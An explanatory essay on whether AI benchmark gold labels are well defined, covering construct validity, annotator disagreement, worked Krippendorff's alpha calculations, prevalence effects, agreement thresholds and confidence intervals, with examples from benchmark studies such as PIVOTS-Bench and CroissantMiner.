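# Inter-annotator agreement as a test of whether benchmark labels are well defined

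## What is a gold label, and when is the decision behind it well-posed?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for AI systems, with an answer for each item and a rule for scoring. The answer that the benchmark treats as correct is the item's gold label. Sometimes this label follows from arithmetic or from whether a program runs, but very often people decide it. For example, they judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or whether a document supports a claim.

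An annotator is a person (or, increasingly, a model) who assigns labels to items by following written guidelines. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators who work independently give the same items the same labels. Benchmark builders report it as a sign that their labels are sound. Other researchers sometimes use expert re-annotation, in which qualified people relabel the items in an existing benchmark, ideally without seeing the gold labels or each other's answers. If the experts disagree with each other or with the gold labels, there is a problem, but the disagreement alone is not enough to identify the cause. The labels may be mistaken, the items may be hard, the instructions may be vague, or the question may have no single answer.

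### How a label comes about

In an example benchmark item, a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot replies that bleach and ammonia together give off a poisonous gas. An annotator must mark the reply "harmful" or "harmless". The benchmark's builders have already made several other choices before the annotator sees this one.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe those earlier choices using a scheme from political science. A team starts with a background concept, the loose cluster of things that people mean by a word, and narrows it to an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. The team then develops instruments from the definition, such as guidelines and rules for combining answers, and applies them to items to obtain measurements. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups. A team might limit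 the definition to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then to countable patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. It only then picks annotators (sociolinguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs a pilot to find ambiguities. Wallach and colleagues keep the definition separate from the instruments so that people outside the technical team can debate the definition directly. If a team goes straight from the word "harmful" to a form with two buttons, each annotator will narrow the concept in their own way.

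Adjudication follows labelling and settles disagreements to produce one label. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole process for labels on AI news reporting. Senior experts explained their reasoning in interviews, a small internal group turned the transcripts into written standards with rating scales, and a largely separate pool of experts applied them. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When experts disagreed on an item, a senior expert settled it, and when disagreement over a standard persisted, the team revisited the standard's definition or scale. For deeper differences, which the team calls "reasonable pluralism", it asks a larger group of experts and takes a majority vote if that group cannot agree either.

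Other teams give the final decision to a senior expert. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in research plans, a senior annotator reviewed both annotations and the source evidence, and their decision replaced the earlier ones as the gold label. Unless a team also publishes the individual votes, readers can't distinguish a label that everyone chose immediately from one that won narrowly.

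### Construct, reliability, validity

A label's construct is the property it should capture. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the bleach example, the construct is harmfulness, an attribute of replies. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast height, which a ruler measures fairly directly once researchers decide how to treat shoes and hair, with socioeconomic status, which researchers must infer from observable things such as income and education. Harmfulness is much closer to socioeconomic status than to height.

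Reliability is the degree to which repeated labelling of the same items gives the same labels, whether by a second person or by the same person on a later day. Construct validity is the degree to which labels or scores capture the construct they are meant to measure. For a benchmark, this includes both whether the label "harmful" picks out the harmful replies and whether a system's score over a thousand such items measures its safety. A benchmark with flawless labels would still fail to measure safety if all its items concerned household chemicals. Agreement between annotators helps assess the labels but provides very little evidence about whether the items were well chosen.

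A labelling decision is well-posed if the item and the guidelines together determine one answer for a competent, careful annotator. The decision about the bleach reply is not well-posed if the annotator has only the word "harmful" to go on. It becomes well-posed if the guidelines include the rule "mark as harmful any reply that names the ingredients of a poisonous substance, whatever its purpose", because the answer must then be "harmful". Most people would find that rule absurd because it labels a safety warning as harmful, so a well-posed decision can still yield an invalid label.

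### Four reasons why annotators differ

When two annotators disagree about the bleach reply, there may be a right answer that one of them missed. That annotator may have skimmed the text and reacted to the words "poisonous gas". Annotators can also miss the right answer because they lack knowledge. If the chatbot had wrongly called a dangerous mixture safe, an annotator who knew no chemistry might have approved it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed researchers who work on annotation projects. These researchers mostly described errors as good-faith mistakes caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as judging by keywords.

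Annotators can also disagree because the guidelines leave a boundary open. If the definition is "information that someone could use to injure people", it is unclear whether a warning on every bottle of bleach counts, so two careful annotators can label it differently without breaking a rule. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that labels for evaluative language were hard to assess because it was unclear what the annotators had focused on. It concludes that guidelines must state whether to mark implied attitudes, explicit ones or both.

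Sometimes the label set does not fit the item. The chatbot might follow its correct warning with dangerous first-aid advice, so that "harmless" fits one part of the reply and "harmful" fits the other. Or the text might break off mid-sentence, leaving too little to justify either label. Harvey and colleagues use "impossibility" for items that lack the information an annotator would need, and they suggest adding an option to mark an item as impossible to label. Without that option, annotators have to guess, and their guesses are recorded in the same way as real judgments.

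Finally, both annotators may have read the reply carefully and understood the guidelines, but still disagree because they weigh things differently. One thinks of the many households that the warning protects, while the other thinks of the rare reader who wants to hurt someone. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the seemingly technical dispute over mathematical definitions of fairness is likewise a debate about values, and that people should conduct it openly as one. Training will not remove this kind of difference, but a guideline can overrule it and make the decision well-posed by stipulating which consideration takes priority.

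Disagreement between annotators is compatible with a well-posed decision only if it comes from a slip or a gap in knowledge, and the cause is often hard to infer from the data. In *BenchBrowser* (2026), annotators judged whether test items were relevant to a given capability, and most disagreements in the low-agreement sets were between "relevant" and "partially relevant". *BenchBrowser* interprets this as a sign that the task is intrinsically ambiguous and that the instructions were not at fault. But annotators would also be expected to differ mainly in strictness if the guidelines had left the boundary between the two labels open. A rule about strictness with a few worked examples might have removed much of the disagreement, and the pattern of disagreement cannot show whether it would have.

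### Why agreement is needed, and why it is not enough

The basic argument has two halves. Unreliable labels cannot support fine claims about a construct, and reliable labels may still measure the wrong one.

Both halves are visible in the simple model that Jacobs and Wallach use for height. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error of that measurement. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. If they are large and measurements few, small differences between people disappear in the noise. Labels behave in roughly the same way. When competent annotators would give one item in ten a different label, a gap of one percentage point between two AI systems may depend entirely on whose labels the benchmark happened to store.

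Adding annotators helps only if their errors do not all lean the same way and there is a single h for their average to approach. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the first condition with research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging many such reports gives a precise but wrong answer. Annotators who share a misconception produce the same result, so *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of language models that rate survey responses, treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient. On the second condition, a single h exists when the disagreement comes from an annotator's slip, but not when it comes from a clash of values that the guidelines leave unsettled. In that case, the average of a hundred annotators only records how opinion divides among the people the team recruited.

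Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validation for cases where no available standard of comparison is good enough. One of their examples is a test in which patients see a figure made of dots, and counting the dots is treated as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". The test is compared with a psychiatrist's rating. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. They remark that, on its face, counting dots may be just as good (or poor) a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. A gold label has the same role as the psychiatrist's rating. It has authority because somebody chose it as the standard, and that choice can be questioned.

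Cronbach and Meehl's remedy was to set out how the construct should relate to other things and then test those relations. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should correlate with other signs of anxiety but not with, say, social class. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists modern forms of this idea, including content validity (does the measure cover all relevant aspects of the construct?), convergent validity (does it correlate with other measures of the same thing?) and predictive validity. Consistency counts as evidence only if the theory of the construct predicts it, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". They were writing about the items within a test, but the warning also applies to annotators. They also saw that validation requires people to agree on what the construct means. If A takes aggressiveness to mean open assault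 and B includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it does not.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, moved validity from the test itself to the conclusions people draw from its scores. Messick names two main threats to validity. A measure may leave out part of the construct, or it may pick up something foreign to it, which he describes as "excess reliable variance". Because this variance is reliable, high agreement does not rule it out. If every annotator marks every reply that names a chemical as harmful, agreement is perfect, but the labels track vocabulary rather than harm. Messick places differences between raters, a traditional concern of reliability, within one of six aspects of validity.

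Theorists still disagree about what validity is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network account for research on language models. In Messick's account, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane refined, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has a stricter requirement, that the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. Agreement among annotators would not prove validity under any of the three accounts.

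### Disputes about the task and disputes about the benchmark

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of disagreement that can lead researchers to call a benchmark invalid, one over what the task is (conceptualization) and the other over how the benchmark measures performance on it (operationalization). People who disagree over conceptualization may differ over which abilities the task involves, what counts as a correct answer, or what an "essentially contested" construct looks like. Everyone agrees that such a construct is important but disputes what it looks like, and justice is the standard example. Operationalization disputes arise among people who share a conception of the task but object to the format, the data or the metric.

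To see how common each kind is, Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 46 practitioners in language technology about eight tasks. Respondents rated how clearly and consistently the field defines each task on a scale from 1 to 6, and no task got a 6 from everyone. Sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) were rated less clear, with scores from 2 to 6. Machine translation seemed better defined, but respondents thought poorly of its metrics, which is a sign of an operationalization problem. The survey recorded impressions, mostly from academic researchers, and did not compare the definitions that respondents had in mind, so it is better evidence that practitioners perceive a problem than of the problem's size. In a companion analysis of the literature, they note that two widely used inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, store a single gold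 label per item, although people inherently disagree about which inferences are valid.

Experts who re-annotate a benchmark may share a conception of harm that its builders did not hold. They could then agree closely with one another and still reject many gold labels, even if neither group made a mistake.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the broadest picture of how often benchmark builders address these matters. They used keywords, a language model and then manual checks to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences up to 2024 to 445 benchmark articles, which 29 experts coded using a common questionnaire. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they aimed to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example. About four in ten benchmarks therefore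 had a definition that was both explicit and widely accepted.

The review found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the articles. The standard was fairly low, since an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it coded what papers report, so it doesn't show how many individual labelling decisions were well-posed. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

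Harvey and colleagues studied the teams that produce labels. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, all in North America, then sorted annotation problems into error, ambiguity (too little information in the instructions), impossibility (too little in the item), subjectivity and identity. Identity problems arise when the wrong kind of annotator does the work, for instance when a model labels data meant to capture human preferences. Nine of the ten interviewees raised subjectivity, seven raised ambiguity and two raised impossibility. The group was too small and hand-picked for these counts to show how common each problem is in the field, but the interviewees' accounts show how teams handle such items.

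Most of the interviewees' teams calculated agreement and tried to get it high, although several interviewees acknowledged that high agreement need not mean correct labels. They felt they needed the number for outsiders to accept their data. One team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and could not agree whether an exchange full of interruptions contained one instance or three. It enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement. This made the labels more reliable, but they captured less of the construct because three repetitions of a remark now counted once. The interviewee who described this thought that repetition was part of what affects a listener.

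Three interviewees believed that some items in their data were ambiguous, but said they still needed a single gold label for the work that came next. Harvey and colleagues want teams to find the source of a problem before acting on it. They cite research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay, which does not fix vague instructions. But they don't fully apply their own advice in their table of remedies, which proposes better instructions and a refined label set for both ambiguity and subjectivity. This is sensible for ambiguity. When annotators differ in their values, however, a new instruction will raise agreement by deciding whose judgment the label records, and those who disagree with that judgment will have as much reason as before to think the label is wrong.

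## How is Krippendorff's alpha computed, and what moves it besides disagreement?

Raw agreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, is the simplest measure of consistency, but it is hard to interpret because annotators can also match by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a task in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items, so 90% agreement between annotators who read every item would be slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. It is 50% with two equally likely labels and 33% with three.

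Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, introduced it in 1970, and it became a standard measure in content analysis, where trained readers sort texts such as newspaper articles into categories. The definition is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items and Dₑ is the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled the same labels at random across the items. Perfect agreement therefore gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0, and alpha is negative when annotators disagree even more than the shuffled labels would. Because alpha depends on a ratio, it falls when Dₒ grows, but it also falls when Dₑ shrinks, and Dₑ depends on how often each label occurs.

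### Building the coincidence table

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts with two annotators, Meg and Owen, who label ten items as 0 or 1.

| Items | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to count the pairs of labels within each item in a coincidence table. Every pair enters twice, once in each order, so that it makes no difference which annotator comes first. Item 1 has a 0 from Meg and a 1 from Owen, so it adds one to the 0–1 cell and one to the 1–0 cell. Item 2 has two 1s and adds two to the 1–1 cell. After all ten items, the table looks like this:

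| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| **1** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The total of 20 is the number of labels, and the row totals are the numbers of 0s and 1s. Mismatches account for 8 of the 20, so the observed disagreement is Dₒ = 8/20 = 0.40.

Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 20, without replacement, differ. The probability of drawing a 0 and then a 1 is 14/20 × 6/19, and the opposite order is equally likely, so Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen matched on six of the ten items, only slightly more than the 5.6 matches expected by chance.

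With only two labels, the whole calculation shrinks to one line:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁ / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the number of labels, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of 0s and 1s, and o₀₁ is the count in one of the two mismatch cells. For Meg and Owen, alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), which again gives 0.095.

### More annotators, missing ratings and ordered labels

If m annotators label an item, their labels form m × (m − 1) ordered pairs. Krippendorff counts each pair as 1/(m − 1), so an item with four labels adds four to the table's total rather than twelve. In a second worked example, four annotators use a scale from 1 to 5, and one item receives the labels 2, 2, 3 and 2. Six of its twelve ordered pairs are 2–2, three are 2–3 and three are 3–2. Each pair counts as one third, so the item adds 2 to the 2–2 cell and 1 each to the 2–3 and 3–2 cells.

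The same rule handles missing ratings. An item that only three of the four annotators labelled has m = 3 and adds three to the total. An item with a single label forms no pairs and drops out. Krippendorff's example has 12 items, so there could be 48 labels, but 7 are missing and 1 has no partner, which leaves a total of 40. Alpha is therefore convenient for large projects in which nobody labels everything. But the calculation ignores why a label is missing. If annotators skip the items they find hardest, those items lose weight or disappear, and alpha will probably be higher than if everyone had answered.

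So far, all mismatches have counted equally. On a five-point scale, however, a 4 against a 5 seems a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha takes this into account through a distance function, δ², which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts in both Dₒ and Dₑ:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ oₖₗ δ²ₖₗ / Σ nₖ nₗ δ²ₖₗ

Both sums run once over each pair of different labels k and l. With nominal distance, δ² is 1 for every mismatch. With interval distance, it is the squared numerical difference, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 4 against 5. Ordinal distance treats the labels as ranks. It adds the number of times annotators used each rank between the two, plus half the uses of the two ranks themselves, and squares the total. In Krippendorff's example, annotators used the first three ranks 9, 13 and 10 times, so the squared distance between the first and third is (4.5 + 13 + 5)²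 = 22.5².

The choice of distance function can change alpha greatly. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five annotators rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Most disagreements were one step apart, so alpha is much higher when the distance function reflects the order of the labels.

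| Distance | Krippendorff's 12 items | Hayes and Krippendorff's 40 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.743 | 0.477 |
| Ordinal | 0.815 | 0.760 |
| Interval | 0.849 | 0.757 |

Using ordinal distance means assuming that neighbouring labels are close in meaning. That is reasonable for a scale from loser to winner, but doubtful for "harmless", "cannot tell" and "harmful", because an annotator who cannot tell has not judged the reply moderately harmful. Artstein and Poesio point out that alpha accepts almost any distance function, including several plausible ones for labels that consist of sets, and that each gives a different value for the same annotations. An alpha reported without its distance function is therefore very hard to interpret.

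### Two sets of labels with 90 matches

Suppose two annotators judge whether each reply in two sets of 100 chatbot replies is harmful, and they agree on 90 replies in each set. "Yes" and "no" are equally common in the first set, while "yes" is rare in the second. In both sets, each annotator answers "yes" on five of the ten replies they disagree about.

| Step | Balanced set | Rare-label set |
|---|---|---|
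| Items with two yes labels | 45 | 2 |
| Items with two no labels | 45 | 88 |
| Split items | 10 | 10 |
| Yes–yes cell | 2 × 45 = 90 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| No–no cell | 2 × 45 = 90 | 2 × 88 = 176 |
| Yes–no cell, and likewise no–yes | 10 | 10 |
| Number of yes labels | 90 + 10 = 100 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Number of no labels | 90 + 10 = 100 | 176 + 10 = 186 |
| Dₒ | 20/200 = 0.100 | 20/200 = 0.100 |
| Dₑ | 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199) = 0.503 | 2 × 14 × 186 / (200 × 199) = 0.131 |
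| Dₒ / Dₑ | 0.199 | 0.764 |
| α | **0.80** | **0.24** |

Observed disagreement is identical in the two sets, so the entire difference in alpha comes from expected disagreement, Dₑ. Shuffled labels would disagree on half of the items in the balanced set but on only 13% in the rare-label set, where most pairs of labels would both be "no". The ten observed disagreements are far below the 50 expected by chance in the balanced set but close to the 13 expected in the rare-label set.

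In the balanced set, 90 of the 100 yes labels are paired with another yes. In the rare-label set, only 4 of the 14 are, or 29%, so when one annotator calls a reply harmful, the other usually disagrees. That is still more than the 6.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. The no labels in that set match 94.6% of the time, only slightly more than the 93.0% expected from shuffling.

### How other coefficients define chance

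Most alternatives to alpha have the form (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ mainly in how they calculate Aₑ.

Cohen's kappa, which applies to two annotators, calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies. If one says "yes" to 12% of items and the other to 2%, their chance of both saying "yes" is 0.12 × 0.02. Fleiss' kappa, which applies to any fixed number of labels per item, pools everyone's labels as alpha does but lacks alpha's correction for small samples. Gwet's AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on some items and that a guess is equally likely to land on any label. It estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the annotators use the labels. For two labels, Aₑ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes labels, so expected agreement is low when one label dominates. The older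 coefficient S assumes that all labels are equally likely.

| Coefficient | Balanced set | Rare-label set |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| S | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The two kappas are nearly the same as alpha here because both annotators say "yes" equally often. If the same annotator had said "yes" in all ten disagreements in the rare-label set, alpha would still be 0.24, but Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.26. The two are only approximately equal, and only when the annotators use the labels at similar rates, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, calls them equivalent for two annotators with nominal labels and no gaps. Hayes and Krippendorff regard the rise in kappa as a defect because a systematic difference between annotators is a form of unreliability.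 Artstein and Poesio think the coefficients measure different things. Kappa's baseline is chance agreement between these two particular people, while alpha's is chance agreement between any two annotators.

### Is 0.24 unfair?

Statisticians have argued for decades about how alpha and kappa behave when one label dominates, which is known as the prevalence problem. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that complaints about the "paradoxes and abnormalities" of chance-corrected coefficients have grown since 2013. *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) argues that a good coefficient should not vary widely with the mix of items. It prefers S, which it calls Brennan-Prediger, and AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered labels.

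The critics have a good argument. Suppose every reply really is either harmful or harmless, and each annotator independently has a 5.3% chance of mislabeling any given reply. Two such annotators will disagree on about 10% of replies. If half the replies are harmful, the expected result is the balanced set above, with an alpha of 0.80. If only about 2% are harmful, the expected result is the rare-label set, with an alpha of 0.24. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, so it seems unfair to call them reliable in one and unreliable in the other.

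Alpha's defenders can use the same numbers to argue that the yes labels are unreliable. In the rare-label set, each annotator says "yes" seven times. Only 2% of the replies are harmful, so on average fewer than two of those seven labels are correct and about five are wrong. Krippendorff asks how far we can trust the *data*, and these yes labels can't be trusted very far, even though skilled people produced them. AC1 can miss this completely. If the annotators agreed on "no" for 90 replies and disagreed on the other ten, they would never have agreed that a reply was harmful. AC1 would still be 0.89, while alpha would be −0.05.

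A low alpha can also be misleading when one label is rare. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, an online teaching text, gives an example in which two annotators match on three items out of four, but alpha is exactly 0 because one of them never used the first category. Alpha is also 0 if two annotators judge whether 100 replies are harmful, agree on "no" for 99 and split on the last. The data then contain a single "yes", which has no other "yes" to match, so they provide almost no evidence about whether annotators would agree on harmful replies. The zero should not be read as evidence that they apply the label at random.

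The baselines are also open to dispute. Annotators who read the replies do not draw labels at random from the pool of all assigned labels, as alpha's baseline assumes, and they probably do not choose evenly between labels whenever they are unsure, as AC1's baseline assumes.

I think alpha's defenders have the better case for most benchmarks, because a benchmark uses the labels and not the people who made them. If a safety benchmark tests whether a system recognises harmful replies, an alpha of 0.24 is a fair warning about the labels that matter most, but a poor basis for blaming the annotators or their guidelines. Low alphas on rare labels also appear in a 2026 social science comparison of human and language-model coders. A team that wants to know more about a rare label can add items likely to receive it, but alpha will then describe the enriched sample and will usually be higher than for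 the original mix. The share of matching yes labels, 4 out of 14 in the example, is easier to understand than either coefficient and should be reported with them.

Some benchmark builders report two coefficients. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) asked 22 annotators to check dataset descriptions that an AI model had drafted from research papers. Because 83.4% of the ratings were "correct", the researchers reported AC1 as well as alpha, explaining that alpha can underestimate agreement when ratings cluster on one label. However, AC1 is high partly because of the same clustering.

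### The power dimension in PIVOTS-Bench

The prevalence problem also appears in *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, June 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge the relationship between people in short videos. The labels score each relationship from −2 to +2 on six dimensions, such as how close or how cooperative it is. The overall alpha for three annotators was 0.8125. The power dimension, which records whether one person dominates the other, had the second-highest exact agreement of the six (86.23%) but the lowest alpha (0.6434).

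Zhang and colleagues attribute this to label imbalance. More than 70% of the power scores were 0, meaning the two people were equals, and when one label is so common, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply. They conclude that the power labels "remain consistent and stable in practice".

The imbalance lowers alpha, but it does not seem to fully explain the value of 0.64. Of the 765 final power scores, 544 are 0, 104 are +1, 89 are −1, and 28 are at the extremes. Two people who assigned scores at random with these frequencies would match about 54% of the time. With 86.23% agreement, that gives a nominal alpha of roughly 0.70. Zhang and colleagues report using ordinal distance, which normally gives a higher alpha than nominal distance when annotators differ by only one step. If every disagreement had been between 0 and a neighbouring score, the ordinal alpha would be about 0.77. These estimates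 are rough because they assume that the annotators used each score about as often as it appears in the final labels. The reported value is lower than both, which suggests that some disagreements crossed the middle of the scale, with one annotator recording that the first person dominated and another recording the reverse. A positive score means that the person whose view is being scored has more power, and a negative score means that the other person does, so annotators could easily confuse the direction. People who attribute the low alpha entirely to imbalance will not look for that mistake, which clearer instructions could fix.

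The power labels may well be stable for relationships between equals. However, a model that always answered 0 would match 71% of the final labels without recognising any cases of dominance. The other 29% test that ability, and raw agreement is a poor measure of how consistently the annotators labelled them.

Hayes and Krippendorff require annotators to work independently of each other. Here, GPT-5 drafted the scores and the annotators corrected them, changing 25.3%. People who correct the same draft may agree partly because they all left the same score in place. Zhang and colleagues compared fully human labels with model-assisted ones on 35 videos and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. They acknowledge that this check cannot show whether the drafts were accurate or the annotators relied on them too much.

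### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers usually compare alpha with two thresholds that Krippendorff proposed for content analysis. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. These thresholds reflect a judgment about how much unreliability researchers can tolerate. The appropriate minimum depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do, so a label that decides whether a medical system is safe needs a higher minimum than one that sorts film reviews.

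The other common scale comes from the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 proposed names for ranges of kappa. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". They offered the ranges as an aid to discussing one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and described the divisions as arbitrary. James notes that not all researchers accept the ranges.

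The same number can look good under one scheme and poor under the other. The alpha of 0.64 for power in PIVOTS-Bench is "substantial" in the Landis-Koch scheme but below even Krippendorff's lower threshold. Papers also don't always use the Landis-Koch names as originally defined. Arda and colleagues mark "Landis–Koch thresholds" on a chart of AC1 values but call 0.4 "fair", 0.6 "moderate" and 0.8 "substantial", each one category lower than in the original scheme.

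The number of disagreements that a fixed minimum alpha allows also depends on how balanced the labels are. With 100 items, two annotators and evenly balanced labels, the annotators can disagree on ten items and still reach an alpha of 0.80. If only 7% of all labels are yes, as in the rare-label set, they can disagree on two. For a minimum of 0.667, the limits are sixteen and four. A team can therefore miss the minimum because its annotators were inconsistent or because its labels were unbalanced, and missing it does not show which.

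### Why small samples need confidence intervals

Teams normally measure agreement on a sample of items, and a different sample would have given a different alpha. The effect is largest for rare labels. In the rare-label set, only twelve of the hundred items received any yes label. If the annotators had both said "yes" to two of the ten split replies, alpha would have been 0.46 instead of 0.24. If they had split on the two replies they both called harmful, it would have been −0.06. In the balanced set, the same changes would only move alpha to 0.84 or 0.76.

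A confidence interval shows how much alpha could plausibly vary from sample to sample. Hayes and Krippendorff calculate one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data they already have. Their newspaper study had 239 pairs of ratings after some annotators skipped some articles. They drew 239 pairs at random with replacement, computed alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, around the original ordinal alpha of 0.76.

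The resamples also show how likely alpha is to fall below a required minimum. About 95% of them gave an alpha below 0.80, but only about 1% gave one below 0.70. A team that needed 0.80 would have serious reason for concern, even though the top of the interval is above that value. Hayes and Krippendorff also dismiss the common test of whether agreement is better than chance, because data can pass it easily and still be far too unreliable to use.

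Their interval may be somewhat too narrow, because their method draws pairs of ratings separately, though pairs from the same article are related. Resampling whole items avoids this problem and better represents the uncertainty about which items were sampled. Neither method corrects for a biased sample. If a team checks agreement only on easy items, the interval will be narrow and will describe only easy items.

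### How one alpha can hide a bad category

When a task has more than two labels, strong agreement on the common ones can outweigh confusion over a rare one. *Mutual Information as a Measure of Intercoder Agreement* has an example in which two people sort twelve observations into three categories. They readily agree on the first but confuse the other two, and their overall agreement of about 67% doesn't show which categories they confuse.

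The same thing can happen when alpha looks very good. Suppose two annotators decide whether a document supports a claim, contradicts it or gives too little information. Of 100 items, they agree on "supports" for 46, "contradicts" for 42 and "too little information" for 2. On each of the other ten, one annotator chooses "too little information", while the other chooses "supports" on five and "contradicts" on five.

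The coincidence table then contains 97 "supports" labels, 89 "contradicts" and 14 "too little information", with ten mismatches on one side of the diagonal. Alpha is

1 − 199 × 10 / (97 × 89 + 97 × 14 + 89 × 14) = 0.82

which clears the stricter floor. To test the third label by itself, merge the other two into "anything else". This leaves 2 shared uses of the label, 88 shared uses of "anything else" and 10 splits. These are the numbers of the rare-label set, and alpha is 0.24. The annotators distinguish support from contradiction perfectly in this example but can't agree on when a document says too little. Any benchmark that wants to know whether a system can recognise insufficient evidence would depend on the worst of its three labels.

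An alpha pooled over several questions can also hide low agreement on some of them. In PIVOTS-Bench, the overall alpha is 0.8125, but only two of the six dimensions reach 0.80 on their own. Pooling probably raised the overall figure. The dimensions have different typical scores, so shuffling scores across all of them produces more disagreement than shuffling within one. This increases Dₑ, which raises alpha even if the annotators agree no better.

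In CroissantMiner, annotators rated the drafted entries in 30 fields for each of 102 papers. They were unanimous on 61.5% of the entries, and a majority vote settled 95.0%. AC1 was 0.96 for the field that says whether a dataset is still being updated. For the field that names the dataset's publisher, it was −0.09, slightly worse than chance, even though AC1 tends to run high when one rating dominates. Some annotators took the publisher to be the website that hosts the dataset, some the conference or journal where the paper appeared, and others the authors' institution. Arda and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the field's ambiguous definition rather than to annotator error.

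## What does comparing experts with the original gold labels add?

Alpha computed among expert re-annotators can be the same whether they accept every gold label or reject a fifth of them. To learn anything about the gold labels, a team has to compare the experts' labels with them directly.

The resulting match rate is hard to interpret by itself. If experts match 82% of the gold labels, the remaining 18% could be mistakes in the benchmark or by the experts. Comparing the experts with each other helps, because it indicates how often careful experts disagree.

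### Setting up the comparison

The team draws items at random from the benchmark and gives each one to at least two experts. The experts label the items independently, following the original guidelines and without seeing the gold labels. The team then reports the experts' agreement with each other and with the gold labels, using the same items, coefficient and distance function for both.

Each condition rules out another explanation for a mismatch between the experts and the gold labels. If the experts use new guidelines, they may reject a gold label that was right under the old ones. If they discuss the items, their agreement doesn't show what each would have decided alone. If the team picks suspicious items, the results apply only to those items.

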